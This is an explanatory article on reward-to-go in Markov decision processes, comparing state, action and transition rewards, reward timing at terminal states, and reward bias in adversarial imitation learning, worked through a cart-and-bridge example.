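# Reward-to-go and the choice between state, action and transition rewards in Markov decision processes

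## What are a reward, a return and a reward-to-go?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of choices in which what happens next depends partly on each choice and partly on chance. It grew out of operations research in the 1950s. Economists, ecologists and health-care planners use it, and it is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from numerical feedback.

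An MDP has five parts. It has a set of states, which are the situations that can arise, and a set of actions for each state. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step, and a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step it is delayed. At each step, the decision maker, which computer scientists call the agent, observes the state and takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward.

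"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so if a past event still matters for the future, the modeller has to include it in the state. For example, a chess diagram alone is not a Markov state, because it doesn't show whether the king has already moved, which affects whether castling is legal.

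### The bridge example

For example, a delivery cart at a dock can cross a bridge, which is quick but sometimes ends in a ditch, or go round by road, which takes two steps and always reaches the goal. The MDP has four states (Dock, Road, Goal and Ditch), a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and the following transitions.

| From | Action | To | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | bridge | Goal | 0.8 | 10 |
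| Dock | bridge | Ditch | 0.2 | −20 |
| Dock | road | Road | 1 | −1 |
| Road | the only action | Goal | 1 | 6 |

Goal and Ditch are terminal states, where the episode ends and no reward follows. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) model a terminal state as one that leads back to itself with certainty, whatever the action, and gives a reward of 0 each time. An episode that ends is then an endless process whose rewards are all 0 after it reaches the terminal state, so the same formulas cover tasks that end and tasks that never do.

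A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a random policy chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s). The cart has a choice only at Dock, so "always bridge", "always road" and "toss a coin" are all complete policies.

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from an initial state onward, and a fragment is a finite piece of one. Three trajectories are possible from Dock: over the bridge to Goal, over the bridge into Ditch, and by road to Goal. The policy "always bridge" determines the action but leaves the outcome to chance, so it can produce either of the first two trajectories.

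### Three places to attach a reward

The most general reward function in common use, R(s,a,s'), depends on the current state, the action and the next state. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, points out that researchers often drop one or two of these arguments. The three common forms are therefore R(s), R(s,a) and R(s,a,s').

A state reward, R(s), depends only on a state. *Objectives* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, describes a queue in which the reward at each step is minus the number of waiting customers, whichever service speed the operator has chosen.

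An action reward, R(s,a), depends on the state and the action the agent takes there. In Tetris, a natural action reward is the number of rows a move clears. Van Roy also treats mathematical problem-solving by a language model as an MDP with action rewards. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a small unit of text), and the reward is zero unless the model ends its message after a solution that a checker can verify.

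A transition reward, R(s,a,s'), also depends on the state the agent ends up in. The recycling robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows why this is useful. The robot collects empty cans and runs on a battery. If it searches on a low charge and the battery lasts, its reward is the number of cans it can expect to find. If the battery dies, somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. Both cases have the same state and action but different outcomes. The bridge is similar, since one action in one state can give a reward of 10 or −20.

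Textbooks differ in which form of reward they start from. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022), written for operations researchers, uses either action or transition rewards, depending on the application. Skalse and colleagues use transition rewards throughout. A modeller can turn a transition reward into an action reward by averaging over the next states, though this may lose something important.

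Whatever its form, a reward covers only one step and does not measure how promising a position is. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that earns reward for captures may find ways to take pieces while losing the game. The usefulness of a capture then shows up only in the sum of the rewards that follow it.

### Return and reward-to-go

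Write r_t for the reward at step t, so that r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of all its rewards:

G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

One reason to discount is to keep the sum of rewards finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity, but with γ = 0.9 it adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Another reason is that people tend to prefer money now to money later. Van Roy also interprets γ as the probability that the agent survives each step. If the agent collects nothing after it dies, its expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted sum, and γ = 0.9 corresponds to an average life of ten steps.

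In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) argue that an arbitrary discount factor has little meaning in engineering, where a plan is judged by the time and energy it actually uses. They also derive conditions under which discounting stops an agent from reaching its goal. If every episode ends, one can set γ = 1, which makes the return the plain sum of the rewards.

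Reward-to-go is the part of the return that still lies ahead. From step t onward it is

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

This sum includes the reward for step t itself, and the discounting starts afresh at t: the reward at hand counts in full, however late in the episode it comes. At the first step, reward-to-go and return coincide. After that, past rewards drop out. Taking γ out of every term but the first gives a recursion,

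G_t = r_t + γ G_{t+1},

which makes the quantity easy to compute from the end backwards. In OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same introduction, the code for reward-to-go is a short loop that starts at the last reward and adds its way to the first, in that case without a discount.

On the road, the backward pass starts at Goal, where the reward-to-go is 0 because no rewards remain. One step earlier, at Road, it is 6. At Dock, it is −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4.

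| Step | State | Reward for the step | Reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dock | −1 | 4.4 |
| 1 | Road | 6 | 6 |

The reward-to-go rises along the way because the cart has already received the reward of −1 and is one step closer to the reward of 6.

Reward notation can be confusing because two conventions are widespread. The reward that follows the action at step t is sometimes written r_t, but *Finite Markov Decision Processes* writes it R_{t+1} because the reward and the next state arrive together. The choice of label changes nothing, although actually changing when a reward arrives can matter if rewards are discounted.

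### Values, advantages and the best policy

The reward-to-go is defined for a single trajectory. For the bridge it is either 10 or −20, and an agent at Dock doesn't know which it will be. To compare actions in advance, the agent needs the average reward-to-go for each action.

The value function V^π(s) is the expected reward-to-go from state s when the agent follows policy π. The action-value function Q^π(s,a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π afterwards. Their difference is the advantage,

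A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s),

which measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

For the cart, the bridge is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 8 − 4 = 4, and the road is worth 4.4. An agent that tosses a fair coin at Dock to choose between them can expect 4.2, so under that policy the road has an advantage of 0.2 and the bridge an advantage of −0.2.

An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state, and V* and Q* are its value functions. Here the optimal policy takes the road, with V*(Dock) = 4.4 and V*(Road) = 6. Under this policy, the road has an advantage of 0 and the bridge has an advantage of −0.4.

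The road is only slightly better than the bridge, and its advantage depends on two features of the set-up. First, the criterion is an average. Four in five bridge crossings end with a return of 10, far above the road's 4.4, but the fifth ends with a return of −20, which brings the bridge's average down to 4. Second, the discount factor is fairly high. The road is worth −1 + 6γ and the bridge is worth 4 for any γ, so the two tie at γ = 5/6, about 0.83, and the bridge is better below that.

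All these values obey a recursion like the one for reward-to-go, with averages over what might happen. It is the Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman, who introduced the method behind it in the 1950s. For transition rewards, as Skalse and colleagues write it, it comes in two lines (P(s'|s,a) stands for the dynamics):

Q^π(s,a) = Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) [ R(s,a,s') + γ V^π(s') ]

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

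The first line averages over the possible next states, weighting the reward for reaching each one plus the discounted value of being there by its probability. The second line averages over the actions the policy might choose. The reward is inside the sum over next states because it can depend on the next state, as it does on the bridge. An action reward could be placed outside the sum.

For an optimal policy, a maximum replaces the second average: V*(s) = max_a Q*(s,a). In a finite MDP with γ below 1, these equations have exactly one solution. An agent that has this solution can act optimally over the long run without further planning, by taking an action with the highest Q* in each state. There may be several optimal policies, but at least one is deterministic and uses the same rule at every step. With infinitely many actions, an optimal policy may not exist. Van Roy gives the example of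 a single state with actions 1, 2, 3 and so on, where action a gives a reward of 1 − 1/a, so every action has a better one after it.

### Cost-to-go

Control engineers minimise costs, whereas reinforcement learning maximises rewards, and their counterpart to the reward-to-go is the cost-to-go, the expected sum of future costs. In the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas treats the reward of a stage as the negative of its cost, and the value function as the negative of the cost function. In these terms, the cost-to-go at Dock is −4.4 for the road and −4 for the bridge, so the road is better because its cost is lower.

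*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains the optimal cost-to-go as the smallest future cost still achievable from a given state and time. It gives the example of two robots at the same distance from a target, where a robot moving quickly away from the target can have a much larger cost-to-go than the other.

The translation is not always exact. Georgiev and colleagues, who work on planning, allow only costs of zero or more, so the cart's payments of 10 and 6 would not fit their model as they stand. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward-to-go" for the value function, which is an expectation, while OpenAI uses it for the sum along one trajectory. It is safer to call the sum the reward-to-go and its expectation the value. For example, the bridge at Dock has a value of 4, although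 its reward-to-go is never 4 on any single trajectory.

### Two questions

So far, the rewards have been given in a table. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) associates that starting point with engineers, who typically take the objective as given and look for the best policy. Econometricians often try instead to recover the objective from what people do.

A reward can be attached to a state, an action or a transition, and the choice may matter. For example, reaching Goal gives a reward of 10 by the bridge and 6 by the road, and it is not obvious whether a reward attached to Goal itself, or to the action chosen at Dock, could have the same effect.

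Someone trying to recover a reward may have much less information than a table provides. Suppose an observer learns only how someone ranks the cart's three trajectories, with the safe crossing first, the road second and the ditch last. Skalse and colleagues note that different reward functions can produce exactly the same preferences over trajectories, and that no amount of preference data can then distinguish them. How much does a ranking of trajectories determine about the reward of each step?

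## Can a transition reward be rewritten as an action reward or a state reward?

Anyone who knows an MDP's dynamics can rewrite its transition reward as an action reward without changing any policy's expected return. Converting that action reward into a state reward is harder because it usually requires adding states to the model.

### Averaging over next states

The first conversion gives each action the average of the rewards it can lead to, with the probabilities of the next states as weights:

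R(s,a) = Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s')

The average for the bridge is 4, as before. The cart's other two moves each have only one possible outcome, so they keep their old rewards of −1 for taking the road from Dock and 6 for the last stretch from Road.

*Decision Processes*, part of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a robot on a 10 × 10 grid that moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. If it bumps into the outer wall, it stays where it is and gets a reward of −1. To tell whether the robot bumped, one has to compare the squares before and after the move, because the action and only one of those squares aren't enough. The average reward, however, depends only on the starting square and the action. On the top edge, away from the corners, trying to go up has an average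 reward of −0.7 and every other direction has −0.1. In the top left corner, trying to go up or left averages −0.8, and right or down averages −0.2.

To see that expected returns survive, take the Bellman equation for any policy π and split its sum in two:

Q^π(s,a) = Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) [ R(s,a,s') + γ V^π(s') ]

= Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s') + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V^π(s')

= R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V^π(s')

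The last line is the Bellman equation of the MDP with the averaged reward, so the old values solve the new equations. We still have to show that they are the only solution. Suppose V and W both solve the equations for the same policy, and let d be the largest gap between V and W in any state. The rewards are the same in both, so they cancel when we subtract W from V. The gap in each state is then γ times an average of gaps, and that average can't exceed d. So d ≤ γd, and because γ is below 1, d must be 0. Russell and Song use a similar argument in *MDP II*, a set of Berkeley lecture slides, to show that a standard algorithm for solving MDPs converges to a unique answer.

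The proof holds for every policy π, so the optimal policies stay the same too. The bridge is still worth 4 and the road 4.4. If γ = 1 and every episode ends, there is a shorter proof. Given the state and action at a step, its expected reward is R(s,a) by definition, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. One can average a reward that is itself random in the same way. Skalse and colleagues point out that this loses information, much as averaging over next states does, but that most applications need only the mean.

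The conversion does change the return of a single trajectory. A safe crossing and a trip into the ditch now both have a return of 4. Puterman and Chan therefore offer the averaged reward for criteria based on expected reward. An owner who couldn't accept even one cart in the ditch would need the original rewards, and so would anyone who expected the dynamics to change, since the 4 was calculated from the old probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

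Averaging again, this time over actions, doesn't turn an action reward into an equivalent state reward. The dynamics are fixed, but the action probabilities come from the policy, which the agent is trying to choose. If the cart tosses a coin at Dock, its average reward there is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Giving the cart a reward of 1.5 at Dock whatever it does preserves the coin-tosser's expected return of 4.2, but it changes the expected return to 1.5 for the bridge and 1.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.9 for the road. The road is still the better choice here, but the order isn't preserved for every γ. With γ = 0.5, the bridge is better under the original reward, at 4 against 2, while the averaged reward makes the road better, at 4.5 against 1.5.

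### Adding states

To reward an action through a state reward, the model needs a state in which the agent has chosen the action but hasn't yet seen the result. Russell and Norvig set this conversion as an exercise in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and the usual solution goes as follows.

1. For each state s and action a, add an intermediate state, written ⟨s,a⟩. Taking action a in s now leads to ⟨s,a⟩ with certainty, and s itself pays nothing.
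2. Give ⟨s,a⟩ a single action, which leads to each next state s' with the old probability P(s'|s,a).
3. Each old step has become two half-steps, so use a discount factor of √γ for each of them. Two half-steps then discount by √γ × √γ = γ, as before.
4. Let ⟨s,a⟩ pay R(s,a)/√γ. The agent collects this reward half a step later than it used to, and dividing by √γ makes up for the delay.

To check the result, use the convention that an agent collects a state's reward while it is in that state. The two kinds of state then have the optimal values

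V(⟨s,a⟩) = R(s,a)/√γ + √γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = 0 + √γ max_a V(⟨s,a⟩)

Putting the first line into the second gives

V(s) = max_a [ R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V(s') ]

which is the Bellman equation of the original MDP. The same substitution works for any fixed policy, with an average over actions in place of the maximum.

For the cart, √0.9 is about 0.949, and the added states look like this.

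| Added state | Reward | Value | Value × √0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨Dock, bridge⟩ | 4.216 | 4.216 | 4 |
| ⟨Dock, road⟩ | −1.054 | 4.638 | 4.4 |
| ⟨Road, only action⟩ | 6.325 | 6.325 | 6 |

The last column contains the familiar values of the three choices.

An MDP with n states and m actions in each state gains nm states, for a total of n(m + 1). The cart model gains only three, growing from four states to seven, because nothing happens after Goal or Ditch. Russell and Song already call the pair (s,a) a "q-state" and draw it as a node between a state and its possible successors. The conversion makes that node an actual state, in which the agent spends time.

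Busa's (2017) *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, a blog post of worked answers to the textbook's problems, avoids the averaging by adding a "pre-state" for every transition (s,a,s') instead of for every pair (s,a). Action a leads from s to this pre-state with probability P(s'|s,a). The pre-state gives a reward of R(s,a,s')/√γ and then leads to s' with certainty. Busa presents this as a way to get an action reward and leaves the step to a state reward to the reader. But the reward already depends on the state alone, because the ordinary states give no reward and each pre-state has only one possible reward.

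With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the first construction adds 10,000 states, while Busa's adds one for each possible transition, up to 10 million. But Busa's preserves the return of every trajectory, which matters to anyone who cares about more than the average return. The random choice between Goal and Ditch happens before the agent collects any reward, so a safe crossing still has a return of 10 and a failed one −20.

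### What a state reward cannot do on its own

Now suppose that the set of states is fixed. Under a state reward, the only thing that can make one action better than another is where it leads:

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V(s')

With state rewards, two actions that have the same next-state probabilities therefore have the same value. Suppose the cart can cross the bridge with its lamp on or off, and running the lamp doesn't affect the risk but reduces the reward by 1. An action reward can include this penalty, but no choice of rewards for Dock, Road, Goal and Ditch can, because both actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities. To include the penalty in a state reward, the modeller would have to add the lamp, or the fuel it uses, to the state.

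The original bridge example has a milder version of the problem. We can keep the arithmetic simple by assigning each state's reward when the cart arrives. According to the reward table, the reward at Goal must then be 10 if the cart comes over the bridge and 6 if it comes by road, but a state reward can have only one value at Goal. Splitting Goal into two terminal states solves this.

| State | Reward on arrival |
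|---|---|
| Road | −1 |
| Ditch | −20 |
| Goal, by bridge | 10 |
| Goal, by road | 6 |

The bridge is again worth 4 and the road 4.4. This takes one extra state instead of the three the general recipe took. A modeller who knows the problem often needs to split only the states whose reward depends on how the agent reached them.

Another method needs no extra state. It keeps a single Goal with a reward of 10 and lowers the reward for reaching Road from −1 to −4.6. The return by road is then −4.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 4.4, and all three trajectories from Dock have the same returns as before. But the step from Road to Goal now has a reward of 10 instead of 6, so a cart that started at Road would have a different return. This method also doesn't work for the lamp, where the problem is the choice of action rather than the route.

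Many tasks don't run into these limits. In the grid world of *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, an agent moves around a 4 × 3 grid with one good exit, which has a reward of +1, and one bad exit, which has a reward of −1. Every other square has a reward of −0.04. Since every move carries the same penalty, it doesn't matter that the penalty is attached to the square and not to the move. A state reward can still determine how much risk the agent should take to avoid delay. If the penalty for each ordinary square is between 0.085 and 0.4278, the best policy is to take a shortcut and risk entering the bad exit by accident. If the penalty is below 0.0221, the best policy is to take no risk at all, even though this means repeatedly walking into a wall.

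### What textbooks have chosen

Ronald Howard's *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960), which helped to establish the subject, attached a reward to each transition and then worked with the average reward over next states. This suited his view of Markov processes, which Howard (1963) described as processes where the main interest is in the transitions between states rather than the time they take.

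Operations researchers have kept both forms. Puterman and Chan, who use both, point out that the reward for a single step may sum up many events within it. In a weekly inventory model, for example, stock levels and storage costs can vary from day to day, and the week's reward adds up the costs. If the process stops at a fixed date, they include a final reward, or scrap value, that depends only on the last state, so a single model can contain both an action reward and a state reward. *Exact Solution Methods*, another textbook chapter, uses only the action reward and defines it as an expected value from the start.

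Sutton and Barto's textbook, the source of the recycling robot, starts from a more general model, the joint probability p(s',r|s,a) of the next state and the reward. The reward can therefore be random even when the state, action and next state are known. The action reward is the expected reward given the state and action, while the transition reward is the expected reward given the next state as well.

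The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook uses R(s). In a footnote in *Making Complex Decisions*, they write that some definitions use R(s,a,s'), which makes some environments easier to describe but "does not change the problem in any fundamental way". They refer to Exercise 17.4, in which readers write the Bellman equation in each form, then convert R(s,a,s') to R(s,a), and then R(s,a) to R(s). The same task is *Exercise 17.6* in the online collection of the book's problems. The fourth edition (2020) puts the reward on the transition, as Russell and Song also do in their slides.

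The change affects how one writes the algorithms. With a state reward, R(s) is the same for every action in s, so the agent can pick the action whose next states have the highest expected value. With a transition reward, it also has to count the reward for the move itself. A program written for state rewards will choose badly if it is given transition rewards without a change to how it picks actions. At Dock, it would value the bridge at 0, because both outcomes are terminal, and the road at 6, ignoring the rewards of 10, −20 and −1.

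A fourth form, R(s,s'), depends on the two states but not on the action. Graziano, Gomez and colleagues (2011), in *T-Learning*, observe that in practice most environments have rewards that depend on only one variable, usually the state. They choose R(s,s') because it lets an agent learn that a move is valuable before learning which action reliably produces it. In a simulated balance-beam task with 101 actions, their method took about 23,500 steps on average to settle on a policy, compared with about 675,000 for Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each state and action.

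Converting a general reward to this form has the same weakness as averaging over actions. Graziano and colleagues note that it requires the probability of each action given the move, which depends on the policy. Their learning rule also values a state by the best move out of it, as if the agent could make that move reliably. The rule would value arriving at Dock at 10, although no action available there is worth more than 4.4. They therefore restrict the method to environments where a skilled action can make the valuable moves reliable enough.

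### A formality for planners, an assumption for observers

Skalse and colleagues agree with Russell and Norvig that the choice of form is usually a formality when someone is modelling a task. State rewards and action rewards are special cases of transition rewards in which one or two arguments make no difference. To rewrite a transition reward as a state or action reward, the modeller is free to add states, such as ⟨Dock, bridge⟩, that make the equations work.

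Rewriting a reward can take some effort even for a planner. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) studies the default representation, which comes from neuroscience. It is a matrix with an entry for every pair of states. Each entry sums over the trajectories from one state to the other, giving a trajectory more weight the likelier it is under a default policy and the higher its rewards. The matrix lets an agent quickly recalculate the optimal values when the rewards at terminal states change. The original definition covered only state rewards, although action rewards are common in reinforcement learning.

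Part of the obstacle was the objective. In this framework, the agent pays a penalty for departing from the default policy, and the original penalty compares only the probabilities of the next states. Like a state reward, it doesn't distinguish between two actions that lead to the same states. Tse and colleagues, building on earlier work by Ringstrom and others, replaced it with a penalty that compares the probabilities of the next state and action together. They then had to derive the matrix again, with a row and a column for every state–action pair. With 100 states and 4 actions, it grows from 10,000 entries to 160,000. But with the larger matrix, the agent can now compute the best policy for new terminal rewards without knowing the dynamics.

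Skalse and colleagues argue that the equivalence may fail for an observer trying to infer a reward from data, because the observer may have no data about the added states. A planner can compute with ⟨Dock, bridge⟩, but nobody has watched a cart sit there or asked its owner how good it is to be there. An observer who uses an action reward in effect assumes that the true reward doesn't depend on the next state. One who uses a state reward usually also assumes that it doesn't depend on the action, and either assumption may be false.

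Observers still rewrite transition rewards this way because action and state rewards are easier to infer from values. Suppose an observer knows the cart's dynamics and discount factor, and learns that the bridge has a value of 4. No reward follows Goal or Ditch, so an action reward for the bridge must be 4. In general, one can recover an action reward by subtracting the discounted value of what comes next from the action values, and Skalse and colleagues show that the answer is unique. The state values of a single known policy are enough to recover a state reward. But the bridge's value doesn't determine a transition reward, because any rewards x for Goal and y for Ditch fit as long as 0.8x + 0.2y = 4. The true pair of 10 and −20 fits, but so does 5 and 0, which gives no penalty for the ditch.

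The narrower form gives a single answer, but only because it rules out the other candidates in advance. If the observer asks the owner to compare a safe crossing with a trip into the ditch, the owner will prefer the safe crossing. An action reward cannot represent this preference, because it must give both outcomes the same number, in this case 4.

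## Does it matter whether a reward is paid on entering or on leaving a state?

An agent can receive a state's reward when it enters the state or when it leaves. In the recipe that adds ⟨Dock, bridge⟩ to the model, the agent receives the reward on leaving. In the version that splits Goal in two, the cart receives it on entering. Both timings give the same optimal policies in a process that never ends. When episodes end, the timing can change which action is best, because an agent never leaves a terminal state.

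Suppose an agent passes through the states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on for ever. Its return under each timing is

G_leave = R(s_0) + γ R(s_1) + γ² R(s_2) + …

G_enter = R(s_1) + γ R(s_2) + γ² R(s_3) + …

Every term of the second sum also appears in the first, one step later and so with one more factor of γ. This means that G_leave = R(s_0) + γ G_enter, or

G_enter = (G_leave − R(s_0))/γ

The agent can't choose where it starts, so R(s_0) is the same whatever it does, and dividing by a positive γ doesn't change which of two returns is larger. The same holds for expected returns, so both timings rank all policies from a given state in the same order. The values differ between the timings, though, so two textbooks can print different numbers for the same states and both be correct.

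The time index on a reward doesn't reliably show whether the reward is given on entering or on leaving a state. A reward on leaving is naturally written r_t = R(s_t), and a reward on entering R_{t+1} = R(S_{t+1}). But R_{t+1} can also depend on the state the agent has just left. Sutton and Barto give each reward the same index as the next state, so their trajectories in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* begin S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1. There is no R_0, so an agent gets nothing for being in its first state until it acts. In one of their grid worlds, any action in a special square A gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to another square. The agent gets this reward for leaving A, even though the reward has the same index as the next state.

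### What terminal states change

If the four states of the bridge example have the rewards Dock 0, Road −1, Goal 10 and Ditch −20, then Goal gives 10 by either route. The road is therefore worth more than it was under the original rewards.

If the cart collects rewards on entering a state, the road is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the bridge is worth 4, as before. If it collects them on leaving, it never receives the rewards at Goal and Ditch. The road is then worth 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 and the bridge is worth 0, with no risk of a lower reward, so the best policy is to cross the bridge.

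The remedy is to give a terminal state's reward once, when the agent arrives, as an exception to the rule that rewards are given on leaving. A modeller can get the same effect by adding a final state with a reward of 0 after Goal and Ditch, so that both become ordinary states that the cart leaves once.

| When the cart collects | Road | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| On entering | 8 | 4 |
| On leaving | −0.9 | 0 |
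| On leaving, but once on arrival at a terminal state | 7.2 | 3.6 |

The values in the last row are 0.9 times those in the first, as the formula for endless processes predicts when R(s_0) is 0. Without the remedy, an agent that reaches a terminal state s_T at step T has a return of

G_leave = R(s_0) + γ G_enter − γ^T R(s_T)

The last term depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent's policy can affect both. If every terminal state has a reward of 0, the term disappears, and the timing of the reward again has no effect on which policies are optimal.

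Sutton and Barto avoid the problem by giving the reward on the step into the terminal state, whose value is always zero. They also suggest treating all episodes as ending in the same terminal state, with different rewards for different outcomes. Goal and Ditch could then be a single state, with the rewards of 10 and −20 attached to the transitions into it.

A similar problem arises when the process stops after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. In T steps the agent visits T + 1 states but collects only T rewards, so it misses one state's reward. If it collects rewards on entering, it misses the first state's, which it couldn't have changed anyway. It misses the last state's reward if it collects on leaving, and then has no reason to care where it finishes.

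For example, suppose the cart waits at Goal or in Ditch, collecting that state's reward at each step, and everything stops after two steps. If rewards are collected on entering, the road is still worth 8 and the bridge is worth 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6. If they are collected on leaving, the road is worth −0.9 and the bridge 3.6, so the bridge becomes the better choice. Adding a scrap value for the final state, as operations researchers do, can restore the original ranking. If the scrap value is that state's own reward, discounted by two steps, the road is worth 7.2 and the bridge 6.84.

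### Adding a constant to every step

The length of an episode also matters when someone adds the same number c to every reward. In an endless process, this adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to the value of every state under every policy. With γ = 0.9 and c = −1, every value falls by 10 and nothing else changes. Equivalently, *Relative Value Learning* (2026) shows that adding (1 − γ)c to each reward raises every value by c, because (1 − γ)c + γc = c, and so leaves every advantage unchanged.

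In an episode that ends after T steps, the addition is worth only c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which depends on T. In the bridge example, the original transition rewards make the road worth 4.4 and the bridge 4. Subtracting 1 from the reward at each step reduces the value of the bridge, which takes one step, to 3, and that of the road, which takes two, to −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5. The bridge is then the better choice, as it would be with any penalty above about 0.44 per step.

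If the penalty continued forever after Goal and Ditch, the bridge would be worth −6 and the road −5.6, so the road would still be 0.4 ahead. The order changes because the terminal states keep their reward of 0 while every other step gets worse. According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), adding a constant is harmless if, for each state, all trajectories from it have the same length. This condition holds for endless processes and fixed horizons, but often not for episodic tasks. A constant shift is also a special case of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to each reward for some function Φ of states. The shift breaks the usual rule for episodic tasks, given in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that Φ is zero at terminal states.

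Sometimes the change is what the designer needs. Sutton and Barto set an exercise about a robot in a maze that gets a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting. The robot shows no improvement because every escape has a return of 1, however long it takes. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step gives an escape after T steps a return of 1 − T, so faster escapes have higher returns.

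Sutton and Barto's pole-balancing task shows the opposite danger. The agent moves a cart along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. One version gives a reward of 1 for every step without a failure, so the undiscounted return is the number of steps before the pole falls. Another gives −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, which is the first reward minus 1. Sutton and Barto pair this second reward with discounting and an endless process in which the pole is upright again after each fall, so a later fall lowers the return by less. In separate, undiscounted episodes, every fall would lower the return by 1 no matter when it happened, and an agent that was bound to drop the pole eventually would have no reason to delay.

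### A bias in imitation learning

Researchers met this problem in a less obvious form when they began to learn rewards from demonstrations. In adversarial imitation learning, a program called a discriminator learns to tell an expert's state–action pairs from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for pairs that resemble the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive.

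Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that these methods implicitly gave zero reward after an episode ended. An agent can therefore increase its return by prolonging the episode if the reward at every step is positive, or by ending it early if the reward is negative, whatever the expert did.

Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A looping agent returns from the second state to the first once before finishing. The expert never goes back, so the discriminator gives that step a reward of about 0, but the agent then repeats the first step and collects its reward again. With γ = 0.99 and the rewards they calculate for an ideal discriminator, 0.3 for the first step and 0.477 for the last, the looping agent earns a return of about 1.06, more than the 0.77 or so it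 would earn by copying the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how well an agent could perform from the sign of the reward alone. They fixed an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5 for every pair, so that each step earned the same positive reward, and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. Without demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. On robot-arm tasks where speed mattered, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. They solved this by treating what follows the end of an episode as a state with its own learned reward, and the agent then learned the arm tasks quickly.

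Later work mostly supported the diagnosis but found limits to the remedy. *DERAIL* (2020) turned the example into two tests in which an agent can either move between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased toward long or short episodes will do well on one and badly on the other.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, studied tasks that can end in success or failure, such as crossing a room with lava along the walls. They argued that because the remedy uses one state for all endings, an agent that gets much of its reward there may not learn to tell a good ending from a bad one. The same could happen to a cart with a single learned reward for everything after Goal and Ditch. In the paper's experiments, the method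 of Kostrikov and colleagues learned poor policies in such tasks, although Jena and colleagues used their own version of it and only three random seeds. They proposed the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned that this reward tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, and that agents may then learn to end the episode early.

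In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues made the largest comparison, training more than 500,000 agents. In five of their ten tasks, episodes varied in length and better behaviour made them last longer. Without the remedy, the positive reward did much better than the others on those tasks. Its lead disappeared when they added the remedy, which they called crucial.

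Even an unbiased algorithm can learn a lot from when episodes end. The developers of imitation, a software library for this kind of learning, note that an agent can solve pole-balancing by learning one bit, the sign of the reward. In their view, correcting the bias only lets every algorithm exploit episode endings equally. They recommend episodes of fixed length, and by default their adversarial methods stop with an error if the lengths vary.

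### What software does

PRISM is a model checker, a program that calculates a model's probabilities and expected rewards exactly. Its manual page *Costs and rewards* describes separate rewards for states and transitions. A modeller sets a transition reward by giving a condition on the starting state and an action label, so it is closer to what this report calls an action reward. It can't be 10 for a safe crossing and −20 for a failed one if both have the same label.

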